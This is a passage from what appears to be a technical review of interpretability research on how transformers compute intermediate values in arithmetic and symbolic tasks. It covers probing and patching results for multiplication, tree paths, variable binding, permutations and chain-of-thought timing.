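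The experiment shows that two layers are enough and that the running sum is a sufficient hint. It's weaker evidence that either network depends on this exact value. A target of 31 contains more information than the digit 1 because it includes the carry, and a prediction of 30 gives a smaller loss than one of 10. Another target with the same advantages might have worked as well. A direct test would change the running sum inside the network. In the example, changing 31 to 32 should turn 918 into 928. Bai and colleagues don't report such a test, so we don't know whether the network uses the running sum, even though it can be read from the network.

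*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes Bai and colleagues' explanation, arguing that multiplication only seems to require combining distant digits because we write numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only local steps, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. This is a fair point about multiplication, but a transformer that receives its digits in a line still has to combine distant ones, so the explanation can still be right for the networks Bai and colleagues trained.

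### Climbing a tree

Symbolic tasks avoid one weakness of the probes for running sums, because their intermediate states are names rather than quantities that a regression can approximate. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, to write the path from a tree's root to a goal node. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the root. The network wrote the path without error for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

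Suppose the connections are 3→7, 3→9, 7→12 and 7→5, the root is 3, and the goal is 12. At node 3, the next step could be 7 or 9, and finding which one leads to 12 requires looking further ahead. Working backwards is easier because every node except the root has just one parent. The parent of 12 is 7, and the parent of 7 is 3. The nodes on this backward path are the intermediate states.

The network stores the node it has reached at the last position and climbs one level of the tree in each layer after the first. The first layer copies the start node of each connection to the position of its end node. A linear probe could then read the whole connection perfectly at that position, which it couldn't do before the first layer. In each later layer, an attention head finds the connection that ends at the current node and copies its start node to the last position. With five layers after the first,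 the network can climb five levels.

To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of patching that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. If the layer 3 head supplies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place, however else they differ. These swaps preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five steps. A head whose output had no effect would also pass this test, but information about the tree can reach the last position only through these heads, so at least one of them must have an effect.

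For longer paths, the network starts additional climbs from other nodes. It stores them at positions that are no longer needed, such as those of commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If one climb covers the path from B through C to the goal, and another covers the path from A through E to B, the network can join them at B. Replacing the register activations after layer 4 with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little on paths of five. It had a significant effect on longer paths, which is good evidence that the network uses the stored climbs for them.

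The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The rule helps the network guess when climbing isn't enough. So even a network with near-perfect accuracy can combine a systematic procedure with guessing, and a method that looks only for the procedure would miss part of what the network does.

Brinkmann and colleagues note that their input represents the same node with different tokens at the start and end of a connection, which a language model wouldn't get from ordinary text. They leave open whether large models solve such problems the same way. The number of layers the task needs also depends on whether the model writes out the path from the goal to the root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that writes this path one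 node at a time and then reverses it.

### Following variable assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a related task closer to the report's symbolic expressions. Each program consists of 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, followed by a query for one variable. To find z, the network has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8 and ignore assignments that lead elsewhere. The chains have one to four steps. The network has 12 layers with eight heads each and 37.8 million parameters, and it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

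The intermediate state is the value assigned to a variable so far. In the example, the 8 starts on the line "b = 8", and attention carries it to the b in "q = b" and the q in "z = q". Wu and colleagues tracked this value by patching in activations from a copy of the program with another number in place of the 8, one position and layer at a time. In programs that don't put the answer on the first two lines, the value moved along the chain in layers 6 to 9. It reached the queried variable around layer 10, and heads in layer 11 passed it to the output position. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, so the network doesn't use a separate mechanism for each step.

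In four-step programs, single replacements stopped working after the second variable in the chain, although the network still answered correctly. Perhaps several positions carry the value at that point, so replacing one isn't enough.

The value doesn't change along the chain, so these replacements can't distinguish an intermediate value from an early copy of the answer. Wu and colleagues also swapped smaller parts of the activations on the right-hand side of each assignment. Swapping ten principal components that encode the number had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping 26 components that encode the variable's name did so in 87%. The second result is more informative here because it shows that the network uses the names to follow the chain. The network thus keeps a value together with an address for it, as a program like this requires.

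The network learned a shortcut before it learned to follow chains. Up to about step 800 of training, it had learned only that the answer is a number. It then learned that the number on the first line is often right, because long chains tend to start there, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Accuracy reached 99% only much later, after the network had learned to follow chains. The fully trained network still uses the shortcut when the answer is on the first line, with an early layer sending the number straight to the output position. A researcher who ran patching experiments only on those programs could have concluded that the network never follows the chain.

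### Composing permutations

In the tasks so far, the networks formed roughly the intermediate states we would expect from a person. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found a case where the models did not. Their models read a series of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and predict the order of the objects after each one. For most of the experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on the task, but they also trained models from scratch.

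Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and undergo four moves: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two again, swap the last two again. Applying the moves one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The moves can also be combined in pairs. Each pair moves the first object to the end, so the two pairs turn ABC into BCA and then into CAB. This method gives the final order without computing CBA, the order after three moves.

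With this associative algorithm, the intermediate state at each position is the combined effect of the two most recent moves after the first layer, four after the second and eight after the third. Seven layers are enough for 100 moves, since 2⁷ = 128, whereas applying one move per layer would take about 100 layers. The intermediate state gives the order of the objects only once it includes every move back to the first.

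Li and colleagues tested this by changing the first move in a series and running the model on the changed series. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the series up to some position, and checked whether the original answer returned. If the model works step by step, the position up to which activations must be restored to recover the answer should move along by one per layer. With the associative algorithm, that position should roughly double from layer to layer. Some models matched this doubling. Consistent with this, the number of moves after which a linear probe could read the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth.

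Other models combined this algorithm with a shortcut. Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, a property called parity, which a model can compute in a few layers by counting. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and the model chooses among the rest much as before. In these models, probes could read parity in early layers, and restoring activations too late in the network gave answers with the wrong parity. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model. They point out that a model using a given algorithm must show the matching patterns, but that the patterns don't prove it uses exactly that algorithm.

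Which of the two methods a model learns can depend on something as minor as the order of the training examples. Pythia models pretrained on text tended towards the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended towards the shortcut. GPT-2 models were split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained. Training on parity first pushed models towards the shortcut. The purely associative models generally did better on longer series. A result from one trained network may therefore not hold for another with the same design and data, so researchers should repeat the analysis on several networks.

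### When the equations come out of order

All these networks learned a procedure that works in general, at least up to some length. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* how a small change in the training data can prevent this. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems of one to five steps, such as "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d", which ask for the value of one variable. The problems use addition and subtraction modulo 23, so every number fits in a single token.

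When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although its training data included no problems that long. Patching showed that the effect of the first number moved from the end of one equation to the end of the next through successive layers.

To check whether the network carries intermediate values, Lin and colleagues used problems with different numbers but the same value of d, which is 15 in the example. Changing the first two equations to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" changes a but leaves d at 15, while "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4" changes d to 9. If later steps use only d, substituting activations from the first version into the original run after the second equation should make no difference, while substituting those from the second version should.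 The results roughly matched this prediction, which is good evidence that the network uses d itself rather than the numbers used to compute it.

They then shuffled the equations in the training data. The resulting network solved all two-step problems but only around 40% of five-step problems, whatever the order of the equations during testing. Its accuracy depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in d = 5 − a. The table shows its accuracy when the equations were in forward order.

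| Steps | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network chains the numbers together, using the sign in front of each. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, this gives the correct answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, the 6 and the 2 have to be subtracted, and chaining gives the wrong answer. A network could still solve such problems by keeping track of the signs, as Veldhoen and colleagues' recurrent network did with its running total, but this one apparently doesn't. The network trained on ordered equations was much less sensitive to subtracted variables, even in seven-step problems, so subtraction alone doesn't explain the failures.

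The ordered network's success is less general than it looks, because the variable it needs always comes from the previous equation and it never has to look one up. Wu and colleagues' network learned to look variables up but didn't have to calculate with them. Lin and colleagues' shuffled problems require both looking up and calculating, and an equation often comes before the values it depends on. In its review of related work, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also describes the conditions for learning unwritten reasoning as demanding. In one study it cites, models learned it only after grokking and with training data that combined facts in many ways.

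Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked for direct answers to three-step problems with all values between 0 and 22. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two. The order of the equations mattered much less. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This fits the idea that large models chain numbers too, but we can't tell from accuracy alone what they compute. Chaining also can't explain how Claude handles (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, where replacing 21 or 42 with 63 changed the answer as the step-by-step calculation predicts.

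## Values that can be read but are not used

Bai and colleagues could read running sums from a network that multiplies, but they didn't test whether the network uses them. Experiments on language tasks show why such a test is necessary. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the activations of BERT, an older transformer that predicts single words from the text on both sides, and measured how much worse its predictions became. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did much better than always guessing the most common label.

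Removing many directions can make a model's predictions worse regardless of what those directions contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
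| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could accurately read where phrases start and end, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was removed. BERT could see the word it had to predict, though, which made the task close to copying. When BERT could not see the word, as in its training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points more than removing random directions did. So whether a model uses a property can depend on the task.

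Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, instead trained networks on a task that couldn't require the property. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. For one of the recurrent networks, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

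*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that reads whether a statement is true. The study split the model's activations into features. Removing features that both the probe and the model use changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing equally large features that only the probe uses changed it in 6%, and removing random features changed it in 1%.

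### One digit in another base

Darade and Thorat also tested whether their networks use the values that probes had found in the base-B digit task. With positions counted from 0 on the right, the formula for the digit at position D of N is

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the formula suggests computing 16¹ = 16, then 255 / 16 = 15.94, rounding down to 15, and taking the remainder, which is again 15. The table also shows what happens if we change one of the three inputs.

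| Problem | Bᴰ | N / Bᴰ | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 255, B = 16, D = 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| N = 200 instead | 16 | 12.5 | 12 | 12 |
| B = 10 instead | 10 | 25.5 | 25 | 5 |
| D = 2 instead | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

Three ten-layer networks correctly answered 99.8% of problems with new combinations of N and B. The test prompts gave N first, then B, then D, so D's digit was the first position where the network could compute Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ. Linear probes recovered both values almost perfectly and did best at that position. From the probes alone, we might conclude that the network works through the formula there and passes the quotient to the positions that write the answer.

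To test this, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the answer positions to D's digit in some of the layers. Blocking it in layer 0 had no effect, but blocking it in layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73%, and blocking it in all ten layers lowered it to 32%. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 barely affected accuracy. The answer positions therefore depend mainly on what D's digit holds in the very early layers, whereas the quotient was most readable after layer 2. This is only a hint that the quotient is not used, because probes could also read it quite well in earlier layers.

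In the decisive experiment, the answer positions received information from a donor problem whenever they attended to D's digit, and everything else came from the base problem. Suppose the base problem is N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, and the donor differs only in having N = 200. If the answer positions take the quotient from D's digit, they get 12.5 and should write 12. If the donor instead differs only in having B = 10, they get 25.5 and should write 9 if they use base 16 for the remainder, or 5 if they use base 10.

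The answer never changed when the donor differed only in N or only in B. When the donor differed only in D, the network wrote the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. These results show that the answer positions take only information about D from this position. Changing D usually also changes Bᴰ and the quotient, but if the answer positions used Bᴰ, changing B would also have affected the answer, and if they used the quotient, changing either N or B would have.

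Only the answer follows D's digit in these prompts, so the Bᴰ and the quotient found at that digit have no other way to influence the answer. This rules out only one route, because the answer positions could still compute both values themselves. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at those positions.

The networks still got 93.4% of the answers right with only a fifth of the candidate attention connections, chosen by searching for a small set that was enough for the task. In this reduced version, N, B and D reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes. If the full networks work the same way, they combine the three inputs only where they write the answer.

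### A digit that an ordinary probe misses

Elazar and colleagues assume that a model can't use information that a probe can't recover better than chance. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. Merin, an independent researcher, shows in a preprint that a probe can fail to find a value that is clearly present.

Merin took questions from GSM8K and made ten copies of each, identical except for the last digit of one number. Prompts that differ in a single token like this are called minimal pairs. Any difference between their activations at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. An ordinary probe has to recognise the digit in questions it hasn't seen during training. Merin's minimal-pair probe has the same task, but works on activations from which the average of the ten copies has been subtracted.

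Why this helps is easiest to see with two questions and a single direction:

| | Last digit 3 | Last digit 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in question A | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Projection in question B | 14.1 | 14.5 | 14.3 |

No single cutoff separates the 3s from the 7s in both questions, because the 7 in question A has a lower projection than the 3 in question B. After we subtract each question's average projection, a 3 gives −0.2 and a 7 gives +0.2 in both. The original projections also depended on the digit, but they varied much more between questions than between digits.

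At the last token of the prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary probe was 13 to 27% accurate, depending on the layer, while the minimal-pair probe averaged 85%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Training the ordinary probe on 45,000 questions raised its best accuracy to only 52%. The other three models showed the same gap.

The minimal-pair probe needs the other copies of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt. The gap also depends on how varied the prompts are. In one of the models, an ordinary probe read both operands with 96 to 100% accuracy from bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?" Merin's language-model experiment concerned digits copied from the question, so computed values may be easier or harder to find.

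Merin also added a sentence, irrelevant to the question, about the benches in a nearby park. In one model, the minimal-pair probe read the last digit of the number of benches with at least 96% accuracy at the end of the prompt, but changing the digit almost never changed the first token of the answer. If probes can read even irrelevant inputs, a probe that seems to find a value the model computed may instead be computing that value from the inputs.

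### Copies, mixtures and computed values

The copy ceiling measures how well a probe could do from copies of the inputs alone. A linear probe can compute an ordinary sum from copies of its operands, so Merin uses remainders such as (a + b) mod 5, where copies help much less.

If a and b are each 0 or 1 and the activation holds only separate codes for them, a linear probe can't tell whether their sum is odd. The probe's score has the form f(a) + g(b), with any constant included in f. It would have to be positive for the odd sums, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, and negative for the even ones, 0 + 0 and 1 + 1. But the two scores for odd sums add up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), and so do the two scores for even sums. This total can't be both positive and negative.

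For larger ranges of numbers, a probe can do somewhat better than guessing even when the activations contain only copies of the inputs. To avoid mistaking these copies for a computed result, Merin trains the same kind of probe on a plain list of the input digits and treats its accuracy as the most that copies alone can explain. If the probe on the activations does better, the network has combined the inputs in some way.

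The operation swap tests for generic mixing by comparing problems that are identical except that one adds a and b while the other subtracts them. After removing the effects of the copies, Merin measures what share of the remaining variance each candidate explains:

D₊ = share for a + b minus share for a − b, in addition problems

D₋ = share for a − b minus share for a + b, in subtraction problems

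I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

Suppose the activations favour differences whatever the operation, with a + b explaining 2% and a − b explaining 5% in both kinds of problem. Then D₊ is −3 points, D₋ is +3 points, and I is 0. If the required result instead explains 12% in each case and the other result explains 2%, then D₊, D₋ and I are all 10 points. For a positive result, Merin requires D₊ and D₋ to be positive and I to be at least 0.30 times the share explained by the required result. In the second example, the ratio is 10 / 12, or 0.83. Merin set the threshold using 420 artificial data sets that contained copies and mixtures but no computed result, where the highest ratio was 0.19.

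The first version of this test compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it failed its control. In the control, Qwen2.5-7B solved problems like b = 2 + 3 and wrote down b, correctly in 91% of cases. One token before the model wrote b, the test still didn't detect that b had been computed. The activations there held so much information about the pair of operands that probes could read even random functions of the pair with 99 to 100% accuracy. Comparing accuracies therefore couldn't show that the activations represented b more strongly than other functions of the pair.

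The version based on shares of variance passed two new controls, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral 7B, and gave no false positives in another 420 artificial data sets. The Mistral control replaced one that Merin couldn't score because the model made too many errors, but Merin had already settled the test by then. The test's result was still unclear three tokens before the model wrote b, so a missing signal further from b doesn't show that the value is absent.

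Merin tests whether the model uses a value by replacing the activation's component in the value's subspace with the corresponding component from another problem. The subspace is computed from the average activations for each value. These averages can also contain information about the operands, so Merin first removes the operand's directions from the subspace. For example, if the direction for b is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for the copied operand is (1, 0), removing the operand's direction leaves (0, 0.8), so the swap changes only the second coordinate.

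This precaution mattered in one test, where most of the effect of swapping the subspace for b came from a copied operand. The swap made Qwen write the other problem's b in 30% of pairs, which on its own would have suggested that the model had already computed b at that position. After Merin removed the copied operand's directions, the figure fell to 2%. Swapping only those directions made Qwen write the other problem's b in 96% of pairs.

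### Two places that hold the same country

Merin tested this copy-controlled replacement on the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To name the capital, Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country, an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The test used 1,038 cities, in 25 countries, that the model could match to the right country and capital.

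A simple readout of the token vectors for the city's name, before any layer had processed them, identified the country in 38% of cases, compared with 4% for guessing. Merin removed the directions this readout used from the country's subspace, then replaced the rest of the subspace after layers 8, 12 and 16. The table shows how often the model then named the other country's capital.

| What Merin replaced | At the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
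|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 85% | 0% |
| Country, without the name's directions | 79% | 0% |
| The name's directions | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

A simple readout could identify the country with 92 to 100% accuracy at the prompt's last token from layer 12 on, and with 94 to 96% accuracy at the city's token from layer 8 on. The model used the country at the city's token but not at the last token, a difference that the readout's accuracy would not have revealed.

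Replacing the whole activation at the last token had no effect through layer 20, so there was no effect for the smaller replacement to detect there. Its 0% result shows that it didn't create an effect through normally idle directions, which is the problem Makelov and colleagues raised. The result doesn't show that the method can identify an unused value at a position the model otherwise depends on.

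Small transformers provided a test over a longer distance. They had to combine two numbers x and z, pass six irrelevant tokens, and use the result together with a third number w:

s = x ± z (mod 23)

answer = T[s] + w (mod 23)

T is a fixed table that assigns a new number to each value of s. The copy-controlled replacement showed that all five networks use s at the semicolon after z, eight tokens before the answer. It found no use of s in control networks that had learned a task without this intermediate value. The operation swap gave positive results both at the semicolon and at the irrelevant tokens, where the networks held s without using it. It also gave one false positive in 270 new artificial data sets. The operation swap can therefore help show that a computed value is present, but not that the network uses it.

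### When an intervention fails

An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous. It may have missed the value, as Dalton's edits to carries may have, or later layers may have restored what it removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, while the word itself was visible, probes in later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

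Removing the copy's directions can also remove much of the value itself. Merin showed this with the small transformers, which certainly use s. Removing the directions of both operands left only 26 to 44% of the directions for s, and the test then detected that the network uses s in only three of the five cases. In one of the other two, it classed s as unused, although swapping the full subspace for s changed the answer in 97% of pairs. Removing only one operand's directions left 55 to 67% of the directions for s, and the test then gave the correct result in all five cases, even after Merin made s much harder to locate in the data used to find its subspace.

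A failed intervention therefore needs a positive control, which is the same intervention on a value that the model is known to use. The control value should be about as far from the output as the tested value and about as strong in the activations. If the researchers remove copies, the control value should keep about as much of its subspace as the tested value does.

Replacing whole activations avoids having to find the right subspace. Merin recommends replacing them all at once, at every position between the inputs and the answer, in case the model spreads a value over several positions. The positive control is to replace an operand at its own token.

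The choice of problem pairs affects what this test can detect. Suppose the base problem is A = 1 + B with B = 5, and the donor is A = 3 + B with B = 3, so that A is 6 in both. If the replaced positions carry B, the base problem should now give 1 + 3 = 4, which is neither problem's answer. If they carry the finished answer, the output stays the same, because a 6 replaces a 6. Detecting a carried answer therefore requires pairs with different answers.

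### Why unused values are readable

Some values are readable just because the layers mix their inputs, as N/Bᴰ was in Darade and Thorat's untrained networks. Training may make more values readable, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Darade and Thorat suggest that layers that learn to combine N, B and D at the answer positions may also produce related values at D's digit, where much of the same information is available. This could happen even if the answer positions never read those values.

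A value can also remain in the residual stream after the network last uses it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries in BERT, which may matter before the last layer. When they hid the word and removed the boundaries from single layers, the loss was greatest in the middle of the network. Attention can also spread a value to positions where it isn't used. In four of Merin's five small transformers, a probe could read s at the irrelevant tokens with at least 90% accuracy.

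Unused information can also come from earlier training. Ravichander and colleagues' networks started with word vectors from a different task, and these vectors already contained information about tense. When one network started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In the version where every verb was in the past tense, the probe still reached 63.1%, well above chance, so the word vectors explain only part of the effect. A pretrained language model has learned to continue all kinds of text, and much of what it extracts from a prompt may be useful for questions other than the one at hand.

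Finally, networks may keep information because they have room for it. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters start with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it far more often than chance. The networks solved the task equally well with smaller vectors, but the "c" became harder to detect.

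## Whether values are computed before, during or without written reasoning

When a model writes "B = 5" on its way to an answer, the text doesn't show when the model computed the 5. The model may have computed it while reading the problem and then written a derivation that leads to it, or it may have computed it only when it reached that line. This matters to anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to find out how it got its answer.

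### Probes before and inside the chain

Kudo and colleagues studied the question with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Each prompt began with three worked examples, and the models then wrote a chain of thought in the same format: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. Nearly all the models' answers were correct. Because all problems of one type share a format, the researchers could train a separate linear probe for every combination of position, layer and variable. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a value as computed from the first position where a probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate.

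In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain predicted B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Probes for B first exceeded 90% accuracy at "B = 5" in the chain, and probes for A at "A = 6". Eight other models showed the same pattern, with 29 to 67% accuracy for B before the chain. The probes for A probably did no better than guessing the most common digit, since five of the nine models had the same accuracy, 17.8%. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute both values while they write.

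The threshold makes this look more clear-cut than it is. An accuracy of 50% is far above guessing, and the high accuracy at "B = 5" is almost guaranteed because the model is about to write the 5. Some problems also contained an equation that the answer doesn't need, such as C = 4 + 5. Probes read C with at most 44% accuracy. Kudo and colleagues take this as a hint that the model skips unnecessary calculations, but before the chain, the probes read the necessary B with only 48% accuracy in the same problems, and in Qwen2.5-32B they read C slightly better than B. At that stage, the probes may be detecting little more than the operands.

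The researchers also patched activations in Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the text of the chain fixed up to the token they were testing. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the chain changed the 5 in "B = 5" to the donor's value, while patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5" but not on the chain's "B = 2 + 3", so the model seems to copy the written 5 rather than add 2 and 3 again.

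These results show that the model relies on the most recent statement of the values it needs. They don't rule out that it had already computed B while reading the problem, because the chain repeats both operands just before "B = 5" and the model could compute B again there.

### What the first version concluded

In an earlier version of the paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (December 2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues concluded instead that models solve simple one-step subproblems before the chain begins and do only the longer calculations during it. Their probes decoded B before the chain with 99.7% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, nearly twice the figure in the later version, and A with 54.7%.

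The difference may come from how the data was divided into training and test problems. In the published version, no expression from the training problems, such as 2 + 3, appears in the test problems, so a probe can't pass the test by memorising results. With single-digit operands and results there are only 110 possible sums and differences, so 10,000 training problems would contain each about 90 times. If the earlier training and test problems overlapped, a probe could have learned that a 2, a plus sign and a 3 go with the label 5, even if the model never added them. Under the stricter test, a probe should still be able to read B for new expressions if the model has computed it and represents a 5 the same way whether it comes from 2 + 3 or 9 − 4.

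The first version also contains two patching results that fit either conclusion. The researchers replaced the activations in the problem that probes could read B from. The final answer always changed when the model wrote its own chain, but always agreed with the original chain when they kept it. The replaced activations could also hold the operands, so the model may just have copied a different operand into its chain and calculated from that.

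### When the model answers directly

Merin repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B with the tests described in the previous section. When the model writes out a chain of reasoning, these tests can't settle whether it computes a value before or during the chain. In a check of 40 pairs in Kudo and colleagues' format, Merin replaced the whole activation from layer 12 on, either at the end of B's equation or at the last token of the prompt. This never changed the B that the model wrote, but a model that can recompute B from the chain might ignore an earlier copy.

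Without a chain of reasoning, the model has no written operands to go back to. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of problems correctly this way. A standard probe read B with 58% accuracy at the last token of the prompt and 74% just before the answer, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common digit.

Kudo and colleagues had also tested direct answers, which were 77.8% accurate, and found that no probe reached their 90% threshold. They suggest that a model may not represent the values in problems it can't solve. But a probe for the correct A would be right only about 78% of the time if it read the digit the model was about to write, so the failure to reach 90% is little evidence about whether the model represents the values in problems it can solve.

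In a more informative test, Merin replaced the activations of the five tokens between B's equation and the position that predicts the answer, at every layer at once. These tokens are a semicolon, the letter and question mark of the question, and the "a" and "=" that start the answer line. Merin used only pairs of problems that the model answered correctly. If the model computes B at B's equation and passes it on through these tokens, the answer should change accordingly.

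Pairs with the same answer can reveal a carried B, and pairs with different answers can also reveal a carried answer (see the previous section). As a positive control, Merin replaced the differing operand at its own token. Each test used 1,000 pairs for each of the two operands in B's equation, so each cell has two results.

| Activations replaced at every layer | Same answer: the predicted new answer | Different answers: the donor's answer |
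|---|---|---|
| All five tokens | 0.3% and 0.2% | 8.1% and 8.3% |
| The operand that differs | 90% and 88% | 99.8% and 99.9% |

The middle column is good evidence that the model doesn't carry B forward as a separate value. The effect in the last column could still come from something weaker, such as a partly formed answer or copies of the operands. A later analysis, which Merin had not planned, found most of this effect at the "=". If that sign counts as part of the output, even the 8% fits the view that the model computes neither B nor a partly formed answer while reading the problem.

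The operands seem to stay at their own tokens until late in the network. In the pairs with the same answer, replacing an operand after layer 22 of 28 produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for one operand and 40% for the other. After layer 23, it did so in 1 or 2%. In the pairs with different answers, transplanting from the position just before the answer then produced the donor's answer 76 to 95% of the time. So the model apparently moves the operands to that position and computes the answer within a few layers.

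Merin's results therefore support Kudo and colleagues' account of when this model does the calculation. They don't show whether the model computes B as a separate step at that point, because with single digits the last layers might look up the answer from all three operands at once. A more capable model may well compute separate steps just before it answers, as Claude seems to do with 21 and 42.

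### Activations from a chain in a direct answer

Researchers can also test what written reasoning contributes by copying its activations into a run without any. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this with GSM8K word problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. For each problem, the model first wrote a chain of thought. The researchers then gave it the same problem with an instruction to write only the answer. They replaced the activation at the last token of this prompt with the activation of one token from the chain, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

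Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 89.2% and 19.8%. In both models, at least one activation replacement led to the correct answer for more than 99% of the problems, including many where the chain of thought had gone wrong. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single activation can contain enough information to solve the problem.

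That figure is less impressive than it looks, because they made one attempt for every token in the chain at each of about half the layers. For a 150-token chain in Llama, that is about 2,400 attempts per problem. Random vectors of the same length still gave the correct answer in 20.7% of the cases where a real activation had succeeded. The real activations do contribute something, but success rates for single replacements are a better guide to what they contribute.

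| Source of the activation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of a calculation step | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Operands | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

Verbs did more than twice as well as the results of calculation steps, which we'd expect to be among the best sources if the activations delivered intermediate values. Mehrafarin and colleagues see this as a sign that words encode richer information about the solution than numbers do.

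A simpler explanation is that the verbs make the model start reasoning in writing despite the instruction. The model could generate up to 400 tokens after a replacement, and activations from verbs led it to write a full chain of reasoning 30% of the time. In Llama, the answer was correct in 62.5% of cases where the replacement produced a full chain, but in only 10.8% where it produced just a short answer, barely more than the 8.7% without any replacement.

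The effect of token position also fits this explanation. Activations from the first quarter of the chain, when the model has computed the least, succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% in Llama). When the researchers allowed long continuations, a single combination of early token and layer solved 71 to 80% of the problems. When they allowed fewer than 25 tokens, which leaves little room for a new chain, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over 50 or more combinations. Late activations may therefore contain parts of the answer, though seldom in a form that a direct-answer run can use. Testing activations from a chain about a different problem would help distinguish the two explanations, because those activations could start the model reasoning but couldn't supply the right numbers.

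### Calculating over dots

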